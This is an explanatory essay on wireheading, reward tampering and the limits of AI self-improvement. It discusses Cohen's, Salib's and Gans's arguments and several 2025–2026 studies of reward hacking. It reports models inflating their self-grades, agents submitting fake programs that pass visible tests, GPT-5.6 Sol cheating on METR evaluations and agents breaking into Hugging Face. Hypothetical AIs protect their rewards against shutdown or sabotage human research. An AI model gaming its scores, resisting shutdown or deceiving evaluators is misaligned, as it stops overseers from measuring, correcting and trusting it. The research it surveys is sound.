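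Critics have mainly disputed the claim that the agent would want to control its reward. On Turner's view, for example, an agent could think of the second explanation without wanting to act on it. Similarly, a monk might correctly predict that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it.

Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to seek reward deliberately. If developers keep giving an agent unfamiliar video games and let it play each one 50 times, it has to use its early attempts to find out what raises the score. He expects an agent that learns this strategy from games to try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. His reply shows that a capable agent must be able to pursue a score, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would pursue reward everywhere. People also work out how to score points in a new game, and they do so without devoting their lives to stimulating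 their own brains. Cohen answers that people are born with other desires, which a system trained only on reward would lack.

He concedes that the third assumption probably fails for an agent that has only ever played chess. "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a much simpler explanation than one that involves the Earth, a computer and the memory cell that records the result. But he thinks agents that do useful work in the economy will have to model the real world, so the simpler explanation will lose its advantage.

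The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent looks, since an hour spent testing gravel is a trivial part of ten years but a large part of a day. The fifth may fail if developers physically isolate the agent well enough. In 2022 Cohen estimated a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without regard to his argument would violate at least one assumption, and said he had deliberately erred on the side of optimism.

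Premise 4 depends on whether an agent that has falsified its reward plans far enough ahead to protect it, and whether it is able to. Most of this dispute does not affect the premise, because an agent with no interest in its reward will not falsify it in the first place. Cohen and colleagues write about agents advanced enough to defeat people. A weak robot that jams its scale in its first week has the same motive to protect itself, but the inspector may switch it off the next morning.

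### Agents that would stop

*Superintelligence 12* mentions short time horizons and goals that are easy to fulfil as reasons an AI might not invest in infrastructure or in its own intelligence. An agent that wants only to be 90 percent sure of keeping its reward for another year has no reason to upgrade if its risk of shutdown is already 10 percent.

Designers can deliberately make an agent short-sighted. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe an agent that works in separate episodes, alongside a human operator in a sealed room. Opening the room ends the episode. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier paper on the idea, the agent values a plan only by its expected reward over the *m* steps of one episode. Anything the agent caused in the outside world would happen after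 the episode ended, so it would not affect that reward.

Cohen and colleagues show that, under an assumption they also examine empirically, the agent eventually learns that interfering with the outside world doesn't affect its reward. It still becomes at least as good at earning reward as a human mentor, so an agent can be both short-sighted and competent. But the result concerns a theoretical agent that nobody could run. Someone who found a short-sighted agent too limited might also lengthen its horizon, which would again give it a reason to protect its reward.

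How far ahead an AI looks matters even if only one part of it seeks high scores. *Superintelligence and wireheading* describes an AI with one component that rates possible plans and another that chooses among them. If the chooser became much more capable, it might act to make the rater give inflated ratings later, and it would then have a reason to protect the rater. A reader asked why anyone would train the chooser to raise future ratings instead of making the present decision well. If its training gave it no interest in future ratings, it would have no reason to inflate them or to protect the rater.

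An agent that can set its reward to the maximum could presumably also set its estimate of its own survival to 100 percent and stop worrying about inspectors, which would be much easier than defeating them. But a planner that judges this edit by its present estimate of its survival will see that becoming complacent would make it easier to scrap, so the edit would lower its expected reward. The agent would make the edit only by accident, or if it judged plans by the beliefs it would have afterwards.

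What an agent does after wireheading also depends on which part it changes. Robot A still wants high readings after jamming the scale, so it still cares whether it survives. If it instead replaced its goal with a function that gives the same maximum value to every possible future, including those in which it is switched off, no plan would be better than any other and it would have no reason to do anything. Premise 4 is true of this agent. But a far-sighted reward maximiser would not make this change without precautions, because it could foresee that its indifferent successor might let someone end the reward.

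Bostrom gives a real example similar to the self-pruning of Eubanks's robot. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. A robot whose reward was completely secure might likewise remove a planner that used power but no longer had a use. Bostrom notes that information has no value as a means to an agent's goals if it will never affect the agent's decisions.

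Removing its own parts makes sense for 0x2A only up to a point. The sea squirt digests part of its brain but keeps the organs it needs to stay alive. 0x2A keeps nothing functional, so it must also lose its motivator and its battery. A robot that wanted reward next year would keep both, along with whatever it needed to repair them. A robot would remove everything only if it were short-sighted, indifferent to the future or mistaken about what it was removing.

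### What developers throw away

Eubanks allowed that a population of machines might keep improving even if every member eventually failed, provided they reproduced first. AI systems don't need to reproduce, because developers can keep copies. If each upgrade carried a 5 percent risk of fatal decline, a single robot would probably not survive 50 upgrades, but developers who restored the last working version after every failure would need only about 53 attempts, on average, to complete all 50. If 99 percent of attempts failed, they would need about 5,000, which would be slow and expensive. Progress would stop only if every attempt at some upgrade failed.

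This calculation assumes that each attempt has a fresh chance of success and that developers can recognise a failure, which is easy when the AI is idle. One reader of *The Lebowski Theorem* expected that if an AI hacked its own reward, people would turn it off within a few days. The reader suggested that the AI could instead build a second AI to maximise its reward, and then stay at the maximum until the sun burned out.

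Developers who discard idle systems therefore select against only some kinds of cheating. Suppose robot A usually gets a daily reading of 40 by digging honestly. If it jams the scale at 500 and stops working, and its owners scrap it after ten days, its readings total 5,000. If it keeps digging but adjusts the scale to show 60, and nobody notices for a year, they total 21,900. A robot that planned this far ahead would keep digging while inflating its readings, and its owners would probably keep it.

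Tomasik similarly argues that evolution favours organisms that do not fake their own signals. An animal that could feel full without eating would starve. But developers act on what they can see, unlike evolution, which acts on whether the animal survives.

Machines can also try to learn how they are scored without becoming idle. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

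David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, thinks wireheading might still provide mild protection. He argues that superintelligence results from long training, and that a system has to get through the earlier stages without wireheading. If a system designed without safety in mind finds a way to cheat before it becomes very intelligent, it has no need to become more intelligent. Research that makes AI systems uninterested in tampering with their rewards, or makes the rewards harder to reach, could remove this protection before anyone knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Moderate progress in safety might therefore be more dangerous than very little, though Manheim calls this the most speculative part of his argument.

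The valve is most plausible for early systems. A system just clever enough to reach its reward may not be clever enough to anticipate losing it, or to do much to prevent the loss. It may also be short-sighted, in which case premise 4 would be true of it.

An AI that wireheads might stop improving itself, but this would limit AI progress only if its developers stopped too. Critics of Manheim's argument point out that developers would probably shut down such an AI and try another design. People also want AI systems that do something useful, so companies will protect rewards from tampering even if safety researchers don't work on the problem. Manheim replied that his point was mainly about priorities. He worried that work on nearer problems, such as making self-driving cars safer, could do harm if it removed obstacles to more capable systems without solving the harder problem of making those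 systems safe.

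## Whether an agent that protects its goals must forgo self-improvement

Robot B avoids wireheading because it judges every plan, including plans to change itself, by its current goal, which is ore. A defender of the dependence argument could reply that B must therefore give up self-improvement. Eubanks said something similar about machines that are cautious about all self-change, but a robot that guards only its goals and senses might face the same problem if improving its planner tends to change its goals. Everitt and colleagues' proof that an agent like B keeps its goals relies on the assumption that the agent knows what each change would do, which a robot about to become much cleverer may not know.

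### A smarter successor as a threat

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), argues that an AI that can improve itself has reason to fear the result and will probably recognise this. It also argues that AIs that recognise this could act together to prevent such improvement.

The first claim rests on the usual case for fearing advanced AI. A very capable system could have almost any goal, it would seek resources and its own survival whatever the goal, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the goal they intend. Salib points out that this also applies when the builder is an AI. Suppose a paperclip maker builds a more powerful machine to collect steel. That machine might begin by dismantling the hardware the paperclip maker runs on. Copying its own goal into the new machine may not help either, because the two would be competitors if the goal credits each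 machine only for the paperclips it makes itself.

The paperclip maker could instead give its successor the same reward function, stored as the same code in the same place in memory. Salib thinks even this could fail because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key helped. In a later environment with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. A paperclip maker that earned its rewards by bending metal might similarly come to value bending. Its successor might find that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would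 consider it a failure. The first AI would face the same problem if it retrained itself, because its later self would no longer value bending metal.

Salib's second claim depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning an improved version, which means ensuring that it shares the original's goals. An AI that could already align its successors would improve itself as far as possible, since its goals would be safe, but one that recognised the danger before it could align them would pause. Salib expects the pause, because he thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. To improve itself deliberately, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue goals in unexpected ways, which is most of what it needs to recognise the danger. And since there seem to be far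 more ways to build a capable system than one that is both capable and aligned, it would probably discover unsafe improvements first. So he predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AIs themselves decide whether to continue.

As evidence, he notes that most people can understand the argument for AI risk, but few can advance the field and nobody has solved alignment. Similarly, GPT-4 could explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine learning research. But people are also a counterexample, since many who understand the danger keep building more capable AI.

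Salib attributes this partly to an arms race, and his third claim is that AIs could avoid one. They might show one another their code or work out what exact copies of themselves will do, and there may be only a few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs. But showing code is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because if an AI cannot read its own goals well enough to copy them, a rival may not be able to read them well enough to trust it. Salib concedes in a footnote that this could be a difficult problem.

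An AI might also take a risk that it fully understands. In the earlier example, robot B works at the mine for ten years and digs 10 tonnes of ore a year, or 18 after an upgrade. If the upgrade has a 20 percent chance of giving B some other goal, in which case it digs nothing, upgrading now yields an expected 144 tonnes, compared with 100 without the upgrade. B would stay as it is only if the risk were above 44 percent. But it might do better to look for a way to make the upgrade safe first. If that took *t* years, B would dig 180 − 8*t* tonnes in total, which is more than 144 if *t* is less than 4.5. Salib's argument therefore gives B a good reason to delay the upgrade, but not indefinitely.

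### The specialist that never gets switched on

The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had earlier reached a related conclusion with a mathematical model. He imagines a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, at no cost, and nobody can form alliances. People have strengths *s* from 0 to 1, and a person of strength *s* holds resources *f*(*s*). A paperclip AI starts with no strength but can acquire strength *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*). It can then take the resources of everyone weaker, so it chooses the *y* that maximises:

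∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

If each increase in strength brings in more than it costs, so that *f*(*s*) is greater than the slope of *c* at every level, the AI will want enough strength to take everything. For example, suppose everyone has the same resources, so that *f*(*s*) = 1. If reaching strength *y* costs *y*²/4, the AI goes to *y* = 1. If it costs *y*², the AI stops at *y* = ½ and leaves the stronger half of the population alone. Gans adds that the AI must cover the cost of each step with what it has already taken.

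He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Whoever switches on such a specialist has a control problem if the two have different interests, the specialist is stronger, and it wants more resources than its creator and everyone weaker hold combined. All three conditions hold for the paperclip AI, which has no strength of its own. The specialist would use everything to gain more power, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips instead of some, so the paperclip AI never switches it on.

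The paperclip AI could tell the specialist to hand over everything it acquires. But Gans points out that the specialist would then have to switch itself off when it finished. As long as it saw some chance that it was still needed, it would keep running and using resources that could have become paperclips.

In Gans's model, the AI has a reason to avoid gaining power, but not to avoid improvement in general. The paperclip AI still switches on research specialists, because they have no strength and it can withhold resources from them. So even if Gans is right, robot B could commission better drills. His result also fails if an AI can become more powerful by changing itself while keeping its original goals, and Gans says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible. Salib considers Gans's assumptions contestable and makes his own case without them.

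### Trusting a successor that reasons as you do

An AI that protects its goals might still improve itself if it could prove that its successor is safe. It cannot do this by predicting everything the successor will do, since a successor it could predict so completely would not be much smarter. The Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make, but they understood how it searched for moves and could conclude that it was trying to win. Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report *Vingean Reflection* discusses how an agent could reason this reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

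Suppose robot B acts only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. B wants to build a smarter robot that follows the same rule. B can't foresee the new robot's actions, but it knows that the new robot will have proved each of them safe in *T*. To approve the design, B has to prove in *T* that, for every action, if *T* proves the action is safe, then it is safe.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this impossible unless *T* is useless. By this theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* already proves *P*. So if B could prove that the step is valid for every action, *T* would prove that every action is safe, including blowing up the mine.

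The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves that blasting is safe, then blasting is safe". If we add to *T* the assumption that blasting is *not* safe, the enlarged system can prove that *T* does not prove blasting safe. This is equivalent to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's result the enlarged system is inconsistent. The added assumption therefore contradicts *T*, so *T* proves blasting safe.

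Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines the trust that the agent lacks as a formal proof that whatever a successor concludes will be true. An agent can have this trust in a successor that uses a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. But each generation has to use a weaker system than the last. An agent that starts ten levels above the weakest system can approve a line of ten successors, and the last of them can approve none.

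Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but said these only partly resolved the underlying puzzles. They left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should decide. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes another approach for programs that can inspect and modify themselves, in which each change carries its own proof. If a fixed program checks these proofs, the designers can vouch for that program, and the AI need not prove that its own system of proof is reliable.

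The AI then cannot replace the checker or move to a stronger system of proof. This may not be a severe limit, since mathematicians have worked from much the same axioms for about a century and have kept finding new theorems and better ways to prove them. The Löbian obstacle applies only to an agent that insists on proof. An agent that accepts strong evidence can approve a successor without proof, at some risk of being wrong.

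### A test that is always right

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic test could accept every real improvement and nothing else. In their model, both the agents and the test, which they call a gate, are programs. The gate compares the present agent with a proposed replacement and always stops with a yes or no. An agent scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise.

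Even for this simple score, no gate is always right. Suppose the present agent outputs 0, and the proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, because the replacement is an improvement only if it outputs 1. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that someone can write a program that uses its own full description in this way. Moser and colleagues also prove that no gate that tosses coins can keep its chance of error to one third or less on every proposal, and that a program that searches a stream of proposals for an improvement faces the same limit as a gate.

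They claim no new mathematics, and note that their result about gates is close to Rice's theorem, which Eubanks used. The proof assumes that agents can run for any length of time and that a proposal can depend on the gate. A gate can avoid accepting bad changes simply by rejecting every change. A more useful gate requires a proof of each improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Such a gate must fail to accept infinitely many real improvements, but it can still accept others, so the proof does not rule out self-improvement for an agent that protects its goals this way.

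A gate can be right every time if it has a finite list of proposed agents, enough time to generate them and a score that counts only what an agent does within a fixed number of steps. The gate can then run each one and score it. Running the gate on itself no longer defeats it, because the gate takes more steps than the limit allows.

But the limited score may differ from the one that matters. Moser and colleagues construct a series of upgrades in which each agent does better than the last on the time-limited test and worse on the full set of tasks. With six tasks, it looks like this:

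| Upgrades accepted | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly to count | Failed | Score on the test | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

As this example shows, a robot that relies on such a test could get steadily worse without cheating or altering its goals or senses. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

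### Improving beyond the evidence

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that modify themselves until they can no longer learn reliably. In their main setting, a learner sorts examples into two classes and can enlarge the set of rules it chooses from. They measure the set's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can sort in every possible way.

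Suppose the mining robot distinguishes ore from waste by checking whether a polynomial in one measurement is positive. With polynomials of degree 9, it can fit any ten distinct samples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit to ten samples therefore gives it no evidence about the eleventh. A robot that raised the degree whenever this improved the fit might end up able to fit any set of samples without being able to predict new ones.

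Wang and colleagues consider the set of all rules that an agent could reach by modifying itself. They prove that some finite number of examples is enough to guarantee accurate learning, whatever the source of the examples, if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single unchanging source, and the analysis changes one aspect of the agent at a time. To show that an agent could destroy its ability to learn, they also assume that it can always add flexibility without fitting its data any worse, and that its utility function rewards flexibility for its own sake. An agent may still learn well without the guarantee, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory predicts.

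Their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a change only if it passes two checks:

- **Validation:** the error on a separate set of examples falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is a bound on how far measured error can differ from true error and τ is a chosen margin.
- **Capacity:** the new rules belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension no higher than a cap *K*.

With high probability, every change that passes both gates reduces the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the robot starts with an error of 30 percent, the best rule in the family has an error of 10 percent, and τ is 1 percentage point, at most 20 changes can pass. Designers can set a higher cap if they have more data.

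The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot weaken the gates and the validation examples are a fair sample. As with Turchin's chess program, falsified results could let a harmful change through.

### Upgrades that leave goals alone

Robot B could make many improvements without changing its goals. It could run the same planner on faster processors, make copies of itself or search through more plans before choosing one. If these improvements were enough, it would not have to choose between protecting its goals and improving.

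Faster hardware is the clearest example of an improvement that may leave an agent's goals unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that moving a learner between computers that can run the same programs does not change what it can learn, and changes the number of examples it needs by at most a constant factor, though moving it to a machine with a small fixed memory can make some problems unlearnable. Their theorem is about learning rather than goals, but there is no obvious reason why running the same program faster would change its goals. Salib replies that an AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that great speed could itself change an AI's priorities. He compares it to a simulated human brain running very fast, which would find the outside world frustratingly slow and have different uses for its time. But an AI could use its time differently without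 changing its goals. A much faster robot B, for example, might prefer computer models to test drilling and still want only ore.

Making copies of itself is riskier for an AI. Salib expects most trained AIs to have goals that refer to themselves, since training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. A robot that wants to dig as much ore as possible *itself* has a reason to compete with its copy, while one that wants as much ore as possible, whoever digs it, has a reason to cooperate. Even copies with the same goal might behave in unintended ways as a group, as companies and governments do. A cautious robot could reduce both risks by making copies for a single task and deleting them afterwards.

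The robot can improve its search without changing its goals if the goals are stored separately. In a chess program with one routine for scoring positions and another for looking ahead, a programmer can double the search depth without changing the scoring. A deeper search might find plans that the designers would hate, but the program would be no worse off by its own scoring.

Neural networks generally don't store goals separately from skills. Salib writes that a trained AI's goals are spread chaotically across billions of parameters, and the same parameters also hold its skills. Training the network to plan better could therefore change its goals. This limits the safe upgrades to those that leave the weights unchanged, such as faster chips, longer searches, better tools and larger stores of notes.

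*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system built on a similar restriction. Its base model stays frozen, and the system can change only the surrounding software and a small adapter that steers the model. A statistical gate checks each change against a fixed error budget. Such gates can only select among things the frozen model can already do. Freezing the model does not completely fix its goals, because the adapter could steer its behaviour towards other goals.

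Nobody knows how far an AI could get without changing its weights. Human culture, Yudkowsky's example of weak self-improvement, suggests it could get far. But if the frozen model could not learn some skill, running it faster would not help. An AI that needed new weights to go further would face Salib's problem in full. It could test the new version, but *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that a self-modifying system can seem as competent as before while becoming harder to correct. Trying to prove that the new version kept the same goals would not help much either, because the AI would first need a precise statement of those goals, and it may not have one. Caution would therefore hold back an AI with complicated, unwritten goals more than one with a simple goal stored in a separate file.

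*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects this obstacle to be temporary. It accepts that today's AIs do not understand their own weights, but predicts that later ones will learn to edit them or will design an AI that is easier to understand. They would then probably improve themselves and fix whatever they considered flaws. Salib also expects an AI to resume improving once it can align its successors, so the disagreement is mainly about how long the pause would last. Developers could also end the pause sooner by retraining the AI, whether or not it wanted new weights.

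## What happens when AI systems influence their own scores

Influence over its own scores can hold a self-improving system back. The opposite of premises 1 and 2 of the dependence argument, which say that an AI cannot improve itself very far unless it can alter its reward or senses, may therefore be closer to the truth. Premise 4 describes one way a system could be held back, in which an agent falsifies its reward and loses interest in everything else. A system can also stall while still trying to improve, because it can no longer tell which changes are improvements.

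### How false scores crowd out real gains

Suppose the mining robot's owners improve its software by trial and error. They generate random changes, run each one for a day and keep any change that raises the reading on the scale. One change in 100 makes the robot dig more ore. If the changes can also affect the scale, and ten in 100 make it read too high, about ten of every eleven changes the owners keep will be false improvements.

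False improvements also hide real ones. Once the owners have kept a version that digs 40 kilograms while the jammed scale reads 500, a version that digs 60 with a working scale looks much worse. If a version digs 60 with the scale still jammed, the reading is again 500, so the owners have no reason to prefer it. They could test changes for years without getting a better miner. The robot doesn't need to want a high reading for this to happen, just as EURISKO's credit-taking rule needed no motive.

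The damage depends on how easy real improvements are to make compared with changes that only produce false scores. If one change in five made the robot dig more ore, two-thirds of the changes that the owners kept would be real improvements. A system with many easy improvements left can therefore tolerate some false scores. As it uses them up, real improvements become rarer, but false scores may remain just as easy to produce.

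Selection can create the appearance of progress even when nothing influences the scores. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, imagine a process that tests a starting system and then 99 proposed replacements, none of which is any better. Each score includes a random error, and the process accepts a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of doing this, the second a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, so the expected number of acceptances is:

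1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The best score will exceed the first by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the error. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the process will show an average gain of 5 points, but a fresh test will show none. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If every system had the same error, the process would accept nothing.

Noise of this kind is small and does not consistently raise or lower scores. A system that can influence its own scores can produce larger errors, all in its favour. A self-improving agent also passes its modified components on to later versions, so altered scoring can persist and accumulate. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) both describe this risk.

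### Models that grade themselves

The simplest way to give a system influence over its score is to let it choose the score. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries by their overlap with reference summaries.

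Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was an outside measure of the answer's quality. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was used as the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

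On summarisation, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition soon rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worse on ambiguous tasks because honest work on them yields less reward.

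Cutting the link between grade and reward helped but did not make the models accurate judges of their own work. In the honest condition, the models still inflated their grades by about 0.55 on summaries, although inflation was near zero or negative on the other two tasks. So more than half of the inflation on summaries occurred without any reward for it, and the link accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so.

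Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best policy under simple conditions. Suppose a top grade always earns a reward of 1, and honest work earns at most *r* on average. The model can give itself a top grade in every future round whatever it does now, so inflating the grade now earns at least 1 − *r* more than honest work. If *r* is 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8, however much the model values future rewards.

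The proof explains the high grades better than it explains the low accuracy. A model can write a good summary and still give itself full marks, but the selfgrade condition did not reward good summaries more than bad ones. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic and still got 75 percent of the answers right. Africa and Ting think capable models may treat cheating and real work as two sources of reward that they can add together. But correct answers earned nothing extra here, so Mistral may have kept a skill it already had.

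These were small models with a very easy way to cheat. Larger ones might not cheat, or might cheat more subtly. Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not stop a model that understands its situation from inflating its grades, because it might do so to influence whether people deploy it.

### Convincing wrong answers

A system can also influence its score without setting it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied self-play, in which a model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts. When judging, the model sees the question and the answer but no reference solution. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely and the ones it had rejected less likely.

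Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems, using an answer key the judge never saw. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the key, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points.

The model achieved this without corrupting the judge, so locking up the judge's code would have made no difference. On a sample of 128 problems, an unchanged copy of the original judge accepted 65 percent of the model's wrong answers before training and 89 percent afterwards, because the wrong answers had become more convincing. This is like filling the robot's hopper with gravel, which the scale weighs correctly. Zhou wanted to know whether an answer was right, but the judge responded to how plausible it looked.

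Using several judges did not help much either. Zhou used a panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed. After the self-play training, the panel accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, up from 44 percent. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy the whole panel, the model also became better at fooling a fourth judge that was not used in the training.

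Chen and colleagues give a formula for how much an outside check overstates a system's progress when it shares some of a judge's bias. If the judge's bias in favour of the system's answers grows by *b* points during training, and the check shares a fraction *λ* of that bias, the check will overstate the real gain by *λb* points on average. For example, if the bias grows by 40 points and the check shares half of it, the check will overstate the gain by an average of 20 points. Choosing a judge from a different company does not guarantee a low *λ*.

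Zhou's remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was judging. The judge then accepted only about 1 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when Zhou merely told it to recompute the solution. The judge could solve 93 percent of these problems by itself, but seeing someone else's answer first had swayed it. The remedy works only if the judge is good enough at the task. On programming problems, it made the weakest judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

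Zhou also ran the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. This judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the sample, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. In this experiment, a trustworthy score prevented false improvement but produced little real improvement, which also requires a model that can learn from the score.

A judge can overrate a model only on the answers that the model gets wrong, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the model's error rate. Zhou had deliberately kept the error rate high by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason normally, it got about 84 percent of a related set of problems right, so the gap could be at most about 16 points. After training, it was 9 points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a model from another family, only three of the five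 runs showed inflation.

This ceiling partly protects a mature system on tasks it has nearly mastered. But a self-improving system has the most to gain from tasks it still often gets wrong, and convincing mistakes can be most frequent on those tasks.

Selection can produce the same effect without any training. Zhou had a model write programs and pick the one it judged best. When the model wrote one program per problem, the share it approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When it chose from 16 programs per problem, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed rose from 27 to 29 percent.

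### Visible and hidden tests

Developers can check a program by running it, which is more reliable than asking a judge's opinion. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this check protects them. The study gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could use one set of tests to improve their programs, while a second set stayed hidden. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined those features, as a real user would. In a database task, the agent might see one test for joining two tables and another for grouping rows, while a hidden test did both in a single query.

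The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be larger on longer tasks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by 27 or 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. The fitted trend accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

The clearest case of a fake winning out over a real improvement came in a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. During the search, an agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later it produced a fake that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the fake because it ranked programs by their visible scores.

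Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, an agent wrote separate pieces of code that each passed a visible test but did not work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but an honest programmer who found the combined features too hard to build would produce the same gap. The gap therefore measures how much the visible score overstates the program's quality, whatever the cause. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so greater ability does not necessarily make the problem worse.

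Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and some widened it. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent in which strong models exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within a single round. But in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the agents' tendency to game their scores fell over successive generations. That study used one signal to guide each agent's work and a separate grade to decide which agents survived, and it measured gaming on a type of task that the grade did not cover.

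### A capability that is hard to measure

Gaming also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how capable a system is. METR estimates a model's "50 percent time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

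In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
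|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

None of the three ways of scoring cheating attempts is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out all such attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the resulting estimate is highly uncertain. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

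A system trying to decide whether its own successor was better would face the same problem. The highest of these estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, so a large real improvement or a decline could go unnoticed. Even the lowest figure is reliable only if METR caught all the cheating. METR adds that it could become *more* worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

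GPT-5.6 Sol is also evidence against a simple version of premise 4. It was still a highly capable programmer by METR's lowest estimate, so a model can game some of its tests and still do a great deal of real work. Gaming first makes the measurements less reliable, and later hinders improvement if improvement depends on them.

### Evaluators that evolve

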